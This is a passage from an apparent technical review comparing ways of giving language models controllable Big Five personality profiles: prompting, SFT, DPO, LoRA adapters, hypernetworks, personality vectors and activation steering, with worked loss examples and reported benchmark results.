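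People also tend to write about bad news in diaries. Pal and colleagues found that neuroticism was over-represented in the data and that models trained on it became more neurotic. On a benchmark that scores each trait from 0 to 1, training Llama 3 8B on all the dialogues raised neuroticism from 0.52 to 0.65 and lowered extraversion from 0.72 to 0.60. Training on a filtered third of the data gave 0.56 and 0.71, close to the original scores. But training on a random sample for comparison gave 0.53 and 0.72, so the filter may have helped mainly by reducing the amount of training.

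Their best Llama model could also look up passages from the author's journal during training and when answering. It raised the average over the five traits from 0.77 to 0.80, and almost all of the increase came from neuroticism, which reached 0.70. An average that counts higher neuroticism as progress is a poor measure of how well a model captures personality. The dialogues also have no target trait levels. They can teach a model to write like a particular diarist, but they don't show how a more anxious or calmer person would have answered the same message.

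### Caricature

Generated replies often exaggerate the trait they are meant to show. In Li and colleagues' data, a highly neurotic reply to a mishap with a package begins "Oh no, oh no, oh no! This is a disaster!" In another example, a disagreeable speaker who is offered snacks on a trip to the zoo accuses the other person of treating them as a charity case. Li and colleagues consider such replies a kind of hallucination, because the disasters and bad motives in them have no basis in the conversation. They found this mostly with high neuroticism and low agreeableness.

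Word counts show the same tendency across the dataset. Highly neurotic replies contain nearly three times as many negative emotion words as calm ones, and about twice as many as the original SODA dialogues. Highly extraverted replies mention friends almost four times as often as introverted ones. These differences are much larger than the ones personality traits produce in real writing.

Some differences between the high and low replies contradict earlier research on people. Li and colleagues list 37 links between traits and kinds of words from that research. The replies differ in the expected direction for 27 of these links and in the opposite direction for 10. For example, the earlier research links agreeableness with less use of "we" words, but the agreeable replies use nearly six times as many as the disagreeable ones. The popular idea of an agreeable person is someone warm who talks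 about "us", so Llama's stereotype may have outweighed what the experts learned from Facebook.

When a general model writes all the data, the data reflects only that model's idea of a trait. For example, the "feeling" answers that ChatGPT writes for Machine Mindset show what ChatGPT associates with that word, with no input from people whose preference is known. Vu and colleagues similarly say that personality prompts lead to excessive stereotyping.

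Without instructions about personality, models tend to err in the other direction. *The consistent lack of variance of psychological factors* (2025) reports that AI-generated text reads as if one "average" person wrote it, and that it varies so little in human traits that it stands out clearly from human writing. Asking for a trait moves the text away from this average but doesn't reproduce the variety among people who share that trait. For example, 20,000 replies about neuroticism can still contain only two characters, one who panics and one who stays calm.

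Quality control can make the exaggeration worse. *Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing with Contrastive SAE for Role-Playing LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset with positive and negative examples of each of the 30 Big Five facets, set in everyday situations such as group work or receiving feedback. A second language model checked every item for the right facet, simple language and a clear direction. Ten psychology graduate students then judged 50 items per facet by the same criteria. This is more expert checking than BIG5-CHAT received, and it should catch wrong labels. But requiring every item to point clearly in one direction also removes the mild and mixed responses that people usually give.

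*Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write sentences at 11 levels of dominance and warmth. The sentences nearly always showed a clear trait, while real conversations are full of messages such as "Okay" or "No" that show none. The paper used these sentences for training but tested its system on a more realistic set of 109 messages between patients and doctors, which three experts with a background in psychology had rated. A training set could also include ordinary messages that people at both ends of a trait would answer alike, so that a model could learn when not to display its personality.

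### One reply at a time

Every BIG5-CHAT conversation also ends after one reply, a limit that better wording would not fix. A trait is a lasting tendency, and a single reply cannot show whether someone stays patient after the third complaint or becomes less reserved with a familiar person. Having only one chance to show the trait also pushes the writer to exaggerate it. Vu and colleagues gave their raters texts in groups because earlier research had found that personality takes several messages to show.

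The ten-turn conversations that Cho and colleagues use are a better test. Judges also rate how natural each conversation is, so an agent that overacts can score poorly on naturalness. The trait is still easy to display, because the researchers chose two topics for each trait that would bring it out. A developer would also want to know how a model trained on single replies behaves over a long conversation about something unrelated, such as a tax form.

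## Does training instil a profile better than prompting?

Each training run on BIG5-CHAT took Li and colleagues about 24 hours on four GPUs. A personality prompt takes one sentence, and a developer can rewrite it in seconds. Training is therefore only worthwhile if it achieves something a prompt can't. Several groups have compared the two directly.

### What DPO learns from a pair of replies

SFT and DPO learn different things from the same replies. DPO starts from a log-ratio for each reply, which is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the reply has become since training began. Zero means no change, a positive number means more likely and a negative number means less likely. If a is the log-ratio of the preferred reply and b is the log-ratio of the rejected one, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

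loss = −ln σ(β × (a − b)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The developer chooses β, and β × (a − b) is the margin.

In the pair where Karis either thanks Sharif or rebuffs Sharif's sympathy, both log-ratios are 0 before training and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training gives the thanks a log-ratio of +2 (about 7.4 times as likely as before) and the rebuff a log-ratio of −1 (about 0.37 times as likely), the gap is 2 − (−1) = 3. With β at 0.1, the value Li and colleagues used, the margin is 0.3, σ(0.3) is about 0.574 and the loss is about 0.55. The loss doesn't fall to 0.05 until the gap reaches about 30, so a small β lets the model move far from its starting point before the training signal fades.

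SFT on the thanks would raise the probability of everything in it, including Sharif's name and the ordinary phrasing of a chat reply. These features have little to do with agreeableness, and many also appear in the rebuff. The DPO loss depends only on how much more likely the model makes one reply than the other, so making both more likely by the same factor doesn't change it. In a well-matched pair, the replies differ mainly in the trait, but also in accidental ways, such as extraverted replies being longer.

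Under the same formula, DPO can push a model away from the unwanted reply without making the wanted one more likely. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 also give a loss of 0.55, although the model has become less likely to write the thanks. The loss also doesn't measure whether the trait has reached a realistic level.

### The BIG5-CHAT comparison

Li and colleagues prompted Llama-3 with a short sentence, such as "You are a person with high openness," and compared its questionnaire scores with those of models they had trained. They also tried longer prompts, including one that lists adjectives for the trait. Each cell in the table gives the average over the five traits, first for high targets and then for low ones.

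| Inventory and model | Short prompt | Adjective prompt | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI, 8B | 4.7 / 2.0 | 4.9 / 2.1 | 4.8 / 2.0 | 4.6 / 1.6 |
| BFI, 70B | 5.0 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 1.0 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 5.0 / 1.4 |
| IPIP-NEO, 8B | 4.5 / 2.1 | 4.7 / 1.5 | 4.4 / 2.0 | 4.7 / 2.3 |
| IPIP-NEO, 70B | 4.9 / 1.4 | 4.9 / 1.2 | 4.9 / 1.2 | 4.9 / 1.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training outperforms prompting. On the 70B model's BFI, training can improve on prompting only at the low end, where SFT lowers the score from 1.6 to 1.3, a gain of 0.3 on a scale that spans 4 points. Most of the gain comes from openness and neuroticism.

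The 8B results are mixed. On the BFI, SFT lowered the score for low agreeableness from 2.4 to 1.2 but raised the score for low extraversion from 1.9 to 2.7. DPO training toward low neuroticism appeared to succeed completely on the BFI, where the model scored 1.1. On the IPIP-NEO, however, the same model scored 3.7, almost as high as the 3.8 scored by the model trained toward high neuroticism.

The adjective prompt does at least as well as SFT in three of the four rows and clearly better in two of them. Li and colleagues discount it because many of its words also appear in the inventories. The objection is fair, since a model that has just read "I am talkative" can easily answer the item "is talkative". But the short prompt is also a weak baseline, because developers can write more than one sentence. A fairer comparison would use a detailed description that avoids the inventories' wording.

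These tests also named the target trait, and an extra condition suggests how much that mattered. Li and colleagues prompted the 70B model with ten sample replies from BIG5-CHAT, introduced as the responses of "people like you", without naming the trait. The untrained model averaged 4.1 for high targets and 2.2 for low ones on the BFI, and the SFT model with the same prompt averaged 4.2 and 2.1. Most of the SFT model's strong result therefore depended on the trait's name. Every training example included that name, so training gave the model little basis for showing a trait that the prompt didn't name. The ten replies may also have interfered with the effect of training, and a test with no personality prompt would be cleaner.

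Training had a clearer advantage in how the Big Five traits varied together. In people, openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness tend to rise together, and neuroticism tends to fall as they rise. Li and colleagues calculated these correlations from about 619,000 people's answers to the IPIP-NEO, did the same for each method, and measured the distance between each method's table of correlations and the human one (the square root of the summed squared differences). The distance was 2.10 for prompting, 2.06 for DPO and 1.55 for SFT. Spread over the 20 entries that can differ, this is a typical error of about 0.47 per correlation for prompting and 0.35 for SFT, which is still large for a quantity that runs from −1 to 1. The models' correlations also come from only ten target settings, each at one extreme of a trait, which is a poor substitute for a population.

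Li and colleagues also tested their models without a questionnaire, using their classifier to check whether each reply to social scenarios outside the training data showed the intended trait level. DPO did significantly better than the other methods, while SFT and prompting were about equal. This fits how DPO works, since it trains directly on the contrast that the classifier detects. However, the classifier's bias toward the Facebook data behind BIG5-CHAT applies here too, and a more exaggerated reply would probably also score higher.

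### A comparison that prompting won

Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B toward MBTI types and found that the untrained models played the types more recognisably than the trained ones. Their training set had about 582,000 texts. Most were forum posts from the Kaggle MBTI collection, and about 13 percent came from DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations. DailyDialog has no personality labels, so they labelled its conversations with a classifier trained on the forum posts. They trained the models using SFT with LoRA adapters of rank 16 and rank 32.

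The test consisted of conversations between two characters with assigned types. In one scenario, colleagues decide who should lead the next team meeting. In another, relief workers plan how to distribute medical supplies after a disaster. In the third, neighbours argue in a supermarket because one of them is ignoring an order to wear a mask. Each model produced 15 conversations for each of five pairs of types in each scenario, or 225 in total. Both trained and untrained models received the speaker's type in the prompt, so the test compared prompting alone with prompting plus training.

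Three other language models then read the dialogues, marked passages that suggested a preference and proposed a type for each speaker. The table shows how often their consensus matched the intended preference, in percent. For the trained models, the first figure is for the smaller adapter.

| Preference | Ministral, untrained | Ministral, trained | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
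| Extraversion or introversion | 59.6 | 46.2, 44.9 | 53.3 | 45.8, 42.9 |
| Sensing or intuition | 62.0 | 50.0, 52.4 | 60.4 | 52.9, 54.9 |
| Thinking or feeling | 82.0 | 73.8, 72.9 | 79.1 | 77.8, 75.8 |
| Judging or perceiving | 76.0 | 63.3, 68.7 | 72.9 | 67.3, 66.9 |

The untrained model did better than the trained one in all 16 comparisons. Krabbe and Shi checked the differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the judges got one model right and the other wrong, and found 15 of them significant. On extraversion, the trained models did worse than chance. Averaged over the preferences, the untrained models also did better in each of the three scenarios.

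The judges often disagreed, which makes the result less certain. Krabbe and Shi measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when the judges agree perfectly. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. No model reached 0.8 on any preference, and for sensing or intuition the values ran from 0.02 to 0.16. For example, when one character remarked that six months ago nobody would have believed in compulsory masks, two judges took the hypothetical as a sign of intuition, while the third chose sensing because they thought the remark was about practical, present matters.

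Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the models, so it doesn't easily explain why the untrained ones won every time. A bias shared by the judges could explain it. All three judges belong to the Qwen and Mistral families, like the models under test, and they may recognise a stereotyped INTJ more easily than a natural one. Krabbe and Shi had no human raters to check for such a bias.

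A simpler explanation is that people write forum posts differently from how they talk to a colleague, and the trained models picked up the forum style. One character criticises someone harshly and then signs off with "Love you lots!", which would suit a social media post better than a meeting. Conversations might have corrected this, but they were a small part of the training data, and their labels came from the guesses of a classifier trained on forum posts. Training did make Qwen's wording more varied, raising its share of distinct two-word sequences from 43 percent to about 55 percent, but Ministral's did not improve. Krabbe and Shi's result therefore counts against training on forum posts more than against training in general. It also fits Rajput and colleagues' finding that, with student essays, none of three training methods clearly beat the untrained models.

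### Adapters, prompts and steering side by side

*Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA adapters, one for each trait, with prompts that contained example replies. It tested both methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and also tested activation steering on Gemma. A classifier scored how much more often the models showed the target trait than before, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gain.

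| Trait | Gemma, prompt | Gemma, adapter | Gemma, steering | Llama, prompt | Llama, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Agreeableness | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Neuroticism | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Openness | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Handa and colleagues report that adapters gave the strongest results on average, but the whole advantage comes from agreeableness. Without that trait, prompting averages 0.73 on both models, against 0.68 for the adapters on Gemma and 0.70 on Llama. Openness hardly changed with any method, which the researchers attribute to the models already being open. The test also favoured the adapters, because its messages came from the same collection as their training data.

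Results also depend on how personality is measured. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak et al., 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B with a multiple-choice questionnaire, open-ended answers to everyday situations, and a classifier of writing style. For extraversion, SFT and DPO did well on the questionnaire but worse on the other two. One likely reason is that the training data consisted of statements expressing a trait or its absence, which are closer to questionnaire items than to conversation. Prompting was the strongest method overall across the five traits, but it could make a trait too strong. When the prompt included examples, nearly all the extraverted model's answers to the everyday situations got the maximum score.

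Steering can match a prompt in strength, but it easily damages the writing. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, had GPT-4.1 score Llama 3.1 8B on 50 behaviors, from Big Five traits to talking like a pirate. On personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and prompting 87.9. But across all 50 behaviors, steered answers averaged only 44 for relevance to the question, while prompted answers from Llama and GPT-4 averaged around 80. Banayeeanzade and colleagues got better results by steering only two middle layers, with a strength they had to find separately for each model. Prompts can also override steering, as explicit personality cues consistently did in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025). That paper describes fine-tuning as more reliable for broad use but did not test this.

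Most of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The closest evidence for a larger model concerns characters rather than trait profiles. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4.1 the identities of Voldemort and Stalin, either by fine-tuning or with a two-sentence system prompt, an instruction that a developer places before the conversation. It measured how firmly the model kept to the identity, including when a user told it to step out of character and say what it really was. The prompt matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of identity, but fine-tuning shifted the model's answers further toward harmful values on a few measures.

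The prompt result held up when the researchers reworded the instruction and used a second judge. But GPT-4.1 had already learned a great deal about Voldemort, and a short prompt was enough to elicit it. Prompting may work less well for a profile such as "fairly low neuroticism, otherwise average", which doesn't correspond to a famous character. The trained models in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier. If newer models follow instructions better, there is probably less room now for training to improve on prompting.

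### When training is worth its cost

Wanting a stronger trait is seldom enough reason to train a model, since a prompt that names the trait already takes a large model close to the end of most scales. Training can help where prompting falls short, as it did with agreeableness in Handa and colleagues' small models. It might also help when a model's developer has trained it to keep its own character. When given a system prompt to be one of the test characters, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35 out of 1 on Berczi and colleagues' overall measure of identity, compared with 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B. Berczi and colleagues did not fine-tune Claude, so their results don't show whether training would have worked better.

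In one experiment on emotions, a trained model wrote only slightly more naturally than a prompted one that expressed the emotion about as often. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tried to make Llama 3.1 70B express emotions, and had GPT-4o judge the results. With a strongly worded prompt and examples, 89.5 percent of texts expressed the intended emotion, but fluency fell to 3.8 out of 5 and coherence to 3.1. An SFT model kept its fluency at 4.7 and its coherence at 4.3, close to the untouched model, but expressed the emotion in only 62.3 percent of texts. A mild prompt without examples reached 62.9 percent, with fluency of 4.5 and coherence of 4.3. A developer who finds a prompted personality overdone therefore has reason to try a milder prompt before training.

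Persistence is the most plausible advantage of training over prompting, but also the least tested. A prompt at the start of a conversation may lose influence as the text after it grows, while trained weights affect every word. Banayeeanzade and colleagues cite earlier research in which prompted models became more sensitive to context as conversations went on and did not form a stable personality. But none of the comparisons above followed trained and prompted models through a long conversation. Krabbe and Shi's dialogues had several turns, but the prompt repeated the speaker's type before each one, so they did not test whether the influence of an opening prompt fades. The two methods may also differ in how they respond to adversarial prompts. A reader of Berczi and colleagues' post doubted their result for this reason, citing research that found a large difference between prompting and proper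 fine-tuning on such prompts.

Training is most clearly useful when the developer can't rely on a prompt. Someone who downloads an open model can delete its system prompt, which also removes the prompted personality. A trained trait can remain. Liu and colleagues tested a trained model with no personality prompt and still found a modest change, although a user can prompt for the opposite preference. A developer who wants a trait to survive without a prompt should also leave its name out of at least some training examples. Otherwise the model may learn to show the trait mainly when someone names it, as the BIG5-CHAT models apparently did.

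## How can several traits be set at once, and by degrees?

A Big Five profile is five numbers, but most training data covers one trait at a time, and only its extremes. Each reply in BIG5-CHAT is labelled for a single trait, so none is labelled "very organised, slightly reserved and a little anxious". Writing examples for every combination isn't practical, because the number of profiles grows from 2⁵ = 32 with two levels per trait to 11⁵ = 161,051 with eleven. Researchers have instead tried learning the traits separately and combining them afterward, or training a network that accepts any five numbers.

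### Separate adapters and mixtures of adapters

The simplest design is to train one LoRA adapter per trait and switch between them. *P-React* (Dan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared this with a single adapter for all traits, where the prompt names the trait, and with a mixture of 16 small adapters. For the training data, ChatGPT picked sentences that strongly expressed a trait from the student essays, then wrote 10,424 conversations around them.

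In the mixture, every adapter contributes to every reply, but in different proportions. If h is the input to a layer and W its frozen weights, the output is

output = W h + c × (w₁B₁A₁h + w₂B₂A₂h + … + w₁₆B₁₆A₁₆h)

Each product BA is one small adapter, c is a constant, and the w's are shares that add up to 1. A router stores a learned list of numbers for each trait level and converts it into the 16 shares. Each adapter has rank 16, so the 16 adapters together are as large as one adapter of rank 256.

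Without further guidance, the router gave every trait similar shares, so the adapters did not specialise. Dan and colleagues therefore penalised similar shares. For each pair of traits, they multiplied the two traits' shares for each adapter and added the products. With two adapters, two traits that both use shares of 0.5 and 0.5 get a penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If one trait uses 0.9 and 0.1 and the other uses 0.1 and 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.18.

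The table shows scores for Llama 2 7B, averaged over the five traits. The model answered the BFI in its own words, and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Method | High targets | Low targets |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no training | 2.80 | 2.87 |
| One shared adapter | 4.76 | 1.54 |
| One adapter per trait | 4.65 | 1.36 |
| Mixture without the penalty | 4.88 | 1.34 |
| Mixture with the penalty | 4.94 | 1.23 |

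Separate adapters performed only slightly better than a shared one. The mixture widened the gap between high and low scores by about 0.3 points, and the penalty added less than 0.2. Llama 2 gave much the same answers whichever level the prompt requested, so outperforming it was weak evidence for the adapters. GPT-4 with a prompt scored 4.58 for high and 1.47 for low, close to the trained adapters.

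The mixture still sets only one trait at a time, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge. A user picks one of the stored trait levels, and the router has no entry for a combination or an intermediate level. In *Trait Activation in Silicon*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use separate adapters for the two directions of each trait and a component that adjusts the adapters' strength to the situation. They report that this coordinates several traits under pressure better than the methods they compared it with.

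### Computing the change from the profile

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Generation of Personalities with Large Language Models*, store no adapters for particular traits. They train a hypernetwork, which is a network whose output is the weights of another network. An ordinary LoRA adapter has two fixed tables, A and B. In their method, called DPG, the hypernetwork computes both tables from the input x, which includes the five target scores:

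output = W x + B(x) A(x) x

The same hypernetwork can therefore produce a different adapter for every profile, including profiles absent from its training data. That data consisted of dialogue by characters from novels and films, some of it written by language models. GPT-4 scored each trait from −5 to 5. The data is very uneven, with 15,458 English exchanges showing high openness and only 1,438 showing low openness.

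The researchers tested DPG on 64 new profiles, which combined four levels each of openness, agreeableness and neuroticism, with conscientiousness fixed at 3 and extraversion at 2. GPT-4 scored the model's answers, and the error was the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the target and scored profiles. The average error was 3.83 for DPG, 5.62 for ordinary LoRA training and 6.21 for a prompted GPT-4. For comparison, a model that matched the two fixed traits exactly and always scored 0 on the other three would average about 6.4.

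GPT-4 did poorly because its prompt also included the name and sample lines of a known character, whose personality often conflicted with the new profile. When Liu, Gu and colleagues removed the character information, GPT-4's error fell to 4.53. DPG's error was 3.92 with a neutral name such as Mary, so its lead shrank to about 0.6. GPT-4 also labelled the training data and scored the results, which favors a model trained on its labels.

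PsychAdapter, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, makes a smaller change. Vu and colleagues leave the original weights alone and train a function that converts the trait scores into an adjustment for each layer. In the version that Cho and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, a layer's activations h become

h′ = h + g(b)

where b is the list of five scores and g is a small trained network with a separate output for each layer. Unlike steering, which finds a direction for each trait and scales it, this method learns how all five numbers together should affect the text. To strengthen extraversion alone, Vu and colleagues raise its score by any amount up to three standard deviations and leave the other four traits at their averages.

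### Adding and subtracting trained weights

Developers can also combine traits after training, by arithmetic on the weights. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, trained ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on BIG5-CHAT, one for each end of each trait. Each took about 40 minutes on two GPUs. They then subtracted the original weights from the trained ones:

personality vector = trained weights − original weights

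To give a model the trait, they add the vector back, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

new weights = original weights + α × personality vector

Suppose training toward high extraversion changes one weight from 1.0 to 1.4. The vector's entry for that weight is then +0.4. Scaling the vector by an α of 0.5 gives a weight of 1.2, halfway to the trained model, and an α of 2 gives 1.8, twice the change from training.

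This worked well for single traits. As α rose from 0.1 to 2, BFI scores followed it smoothly, with a correlation above 0.9. The model answered in its own words, and GPT-4o scored the answers in close agreement with human raters. Agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. With the low-agreeableness vector at full strength, the model wrote that it was "only interested in people who can help me achieve my goal." Past the trained level, the character soon becomes a caricature. At double strength, the model told the reader "you're just a pawn in my game."

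Combining traits is harder because the vectors change the same weights. Suppose high extraversion moves a weight by +0.4 and high conscientiousness moves it by −0.3. Adding both vectors moves it by +0.1, which is only a quarter of the change for extraversion and is in the wrong direction for conscientiousness.

Sun and colleagues tried two existing remedies. TIES-Merging discards small changes, picks the sign with the larger total change and keeps only the changes with that sign. Here it would keep extraversion's +0.4 and drop conscientiousness's −0.3. DaRE deletes a random share of each vector's entries and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it deletes half and doubles the others, extraversion contributes +0.8 or 0 and conscientiousness −0.6 or 0. The combined change is equally likely to be +0.8, −0.6, +0.2 or 0. The average is still +0.1, but the two traits now conflict at only a quarter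 of such weights.

The researchers merged five vectors at a time, testing all 32 combinations of high and low at four strengths. The average correlation between the chosen strengths and the BFI scores was 0.58 with plain addition and 0.65 with DaRE, compared with 0.83 for prompting. On the wording of short self-descriptions, DaRE and prompting scored about the same, at 0.30 and 0.29.

Part of the drop in correlation from 0.9 to 0.58 may come from the narrow range of strengths tested, which lowers a correlation even when the traits don't interfere. Sun and colleagues kept each strength between 0.1 and 0.4 because the model became worse at following instructions when the five strengths added up to more than 2.

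That limit probably reflects something the vectors share. All ten overlap, with cosine similarities above 0.3 (0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction). Training toward any trait also teaches the model to chat like a BIG5-CHAT character. If each vector is a shared part s plus a part d for its own trait, adding five of them at strength α gives

5α × s + α × (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅)

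The shared part grows five times as fast as any single trait, so when each trait is at 0.4 of its trained strength, the shared part is at twice its trained strength.

The shared part also explains an odd result from subtraction. Subtracting a high-trait vector lowered the trait, as expected. Subtracting a low-trait vector should raise it, and Sun and colleagues write that it did, but their printed scores fall for all five traits. Neuroticism, for example, fell from 2.57 to 1.75. The answers included disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings," which suggests that subtraction removed the habit of speaking as a character. Subtracting the low vector from the high one would cancel most of the shared part and might isolate the trait better, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

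Personality vectors transfer to other models built on the same original. Adding the high-extraversion vector to a model trained to play Beethoven raised its extraversion score from 2.4 to 3.9. When asked whether he was shy, the character had previously described a lonely childhood, but with the vector added he replied, "Shy? Me? I am not shy." The same vector, derived from English dialogue, also raised extraversion from 3.15 to 4.44 in a Korean model and from 2.25 to 3.75 in a Chinese one. The low-extraversion vector lowered those scores only slightly, to 3.00 and 2.13. The vectors also changed how favorably a model that describes images responded to a photograph. All these models are versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a vector requires matching weights, so a Llama vector can't simply be added to a Qwen model.

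### A learned prompt, corrected for naturalness

Cho and colleagues' FATE-5, from October 2026, handles the profile and the quality of conversation in two separate stages. In the first, a small network called an encoder turns the five scores into a soft prompt. A model converts the words of an ordinary prompt into lists of numbers before processing them. A soft prompt supplies such lists directly, so they can take values that no word has. FATE-5 computes 64 of these lists from the profile and places them before the conversation. A small change in one score changes the soft prompt slightly, whereas changing a written prompt means replacing one phrase with another.

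The encoder was trained on about 30,000 BIG5-CHAT replies and 16,000 Reddit comments from PANDORA. It was also trained to answer questionnaire items to match each profile. The language model's weights stayed fixed.

This first stage made the model's dialogue less natural, so Cho and colleagues added a second stage with DPO. For each of 200 random profiles, the model wrote five candidate replies. A larger Llama model then rated each reply's naturalness from 0 to 100 and estimated the personality behind it. The reward for a reply was

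reward = naturalness − λ × profile error

The profile error is the root mean square difference between the estimated and target scores across the five traits. The replies with the highest and lowest rewards formed each preference pair, and a LoRA adapter was trained on these pairs.

The weight λ sets how much a reply's profile error counts against its naturalness. Suppose one reply has a naturalness of 75 and a profile error of 35, and another has 50 and 15. With λ at 1, the rewards are 40 and 35, so the more natural reply has the higher reward. With λ at 2, they are 5 and 20, so the reply closer to the profile does.

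Raising λ from 1 to 2 had the same effect on the models' dialogues. The judge models' accuracy at picking the agent with more of a trait rose from 75.3 to 78.7 percent, where guessing would score 50, but naturalness fell from 43.0 to 32.5.

Setting λ to 0 rewards naturalness alone, yet it cut naturalness to 19.4 and accuracy to 62.7. Cho and colleagues attribute this to ties. The naturalness rating has only five levels, so without the profile error all five candidates often got the same reward, and only 37 of the 200 profiles gave a usable pair. If training still ran for its usual 200 updates of eight pairs, it went through those 37 pairs about 43 times, which is enough for the model to learn their accidental features. The replies also shrank to a third of their usual length. The result therefore shows the effect of having too few pairs, and is weak evidence about whether naturalness is a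 good goal on its own.

### Strong traits and natural conversation

Cho and colleagues compared FATE-5 with four other methods on Llama-3-8B. The table gives trait accuracy in percent and naturalness from 0 to 100, first from human raters and then from judge models.

| Method | Accuracy, people | Naturalness, people | Accuracy, judge models | Naturalness, judge models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 73.3 | 74.4 | 63.7 | 39.4 |
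| Steering | 78.5 | 20.2 | 77.3 | 2.6 |
| PsychAdapter | 71.2 | 53.6 | 77.0 | 14.7 |
| DPG | 69.9 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 33.8 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7 | 67.8 | 75.3 | 43.0 |

Steering made the traits easy to recognise but ruined the conversation. FATE-5 matched steering's accuracy and stayed fairly natural, but people found the dialogue from prompting the most natural.

The human ratings are limited evidence that FATE-5 is more accurate than prompting, because they cover only ten conversations per method, each rated by about twenty people. Each conversation makes up about a tenth of a method's score, so a single one could account for much of FATE-5's 5.4-point lead in accuracy. The judge models scored 100 conversations per method, and FATE-5's lead was larger. They also rated FATE-5 more accurate than prompting on Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 13B, though prompting was much more natural on Gemma, at 54.1 against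 39.1.

The choice of prompt matters too. In a separate part of the study, Cho and colleagues used a prompt that paired each score with a level and a short description, such as "spontaneous, flexible, and less structured" for low conscientiousness. On Llama, the judge models gave the resulting dialogue 69.0 for accuracy and 46.2 for naturalness. This prompt halves FATE-5's lead in accuracy and makes the prompted dialogue slightly more natural. Adding DPO raised naturalness to 48.8 but cut accuracy to 60.0.

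FATE-5's advantage over PsychAdapter and DPG may come more from its extra questionnaire training than from its soft prompt, so the comparison doesn't show that a soft prompt is the better design. Cho and colleagues rebuilt both methods and gave neither of them this training. Without it, FATE-5's accuracy fell to 51.3, which is almost the level of guessing and below both rebuilt methods.

A strong trait doesn't always make a conversation less natural. In Dan and colleagues' human evaluation, the mixture of adapters showed the intended trait in 99 percent of cases and scored 4.97 out of 5 for naturalness, while the prompted model scored 4.96. That test was easier, since each model had only one trait to show and each conversation opened with a question chosen for that trait. Nearly every score was also at the maximum, so the test could not have detected a small loss of naturalness.

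### Sliders at the time of use

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, tried to make steering work for several traits at once. Researchers normally find each trait's direction in the activations of an unmodified model. But steering with the first direction shifts those activations, so the second direction no longer fits them. Hoppe and colleagues therefore find the directions in sequence. They steer the model toward the first trait at random strengths, find the second direction in a mix of steered and unsteered activations, and repeat the process for each further trait. A user can then adjust the strength of each trait separately.

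The target profile for Llama-3-8B was high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. GPT-4 scored the model's short answers to the Big Five Inventory (BFI) from 1 to 5. The table also gives perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to a language model and rises when the writing becomes garbled.

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
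| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Directions found separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Directions found in sequence | 4.20 | 4.1 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The sequential method moved all three traits much further and did less damage, though perplexity still rose by 46 percent, just within the 50 percent limit Hoppe and colleagues had set. They also found that the safe strength for each trait falls as more traits are active, much as Sun and colleagues had to weaken their vectors to combine five of them. Hoppe and colleagues' model wrote answers of under 15 words, too short to show whether a conversation would stay natural.

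### Can traits move independently?

Researchers disagree about how separate the traits are inside a model. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that personality traits have approximately orthogonal directions, so moving along one causes almost no movement along another. Hoppe and colleagues found considerable overlap between directions they extracted separately, especially for extraversion and openness, but much less when they extracted them in sequence. The amount of overlap depends partly on the extraction method, so one set of measurements can't establish how a model represents personality.

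Separate directions also don't guarantee separate traits in the text, because a reader may take the same friendly sentence as a sign of both extraversion and agreeableness. The training labels add to the problem because Cho and colleagues gave each BIG5-CHAT reply a neutral score on the four traits it wasn't written to show. Karis's warm, extraverted reply to Sharif therefore counts as neutral on agreeableness. An encoder trained on such examples can learn to add warmth whenever extraversion is high. The Reddit comments have scores for all five traits, but they are only about a third of the data and show personality less clearly.

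Traits are linked in people as well. If two traits correlate at 0.4, people two standard deviations above the mean on one are, on average, 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on the other. Vu and colleagues raise one trait and hold the other at its mean, which describes a less typical person, and the model's training data contains less writing by such people.

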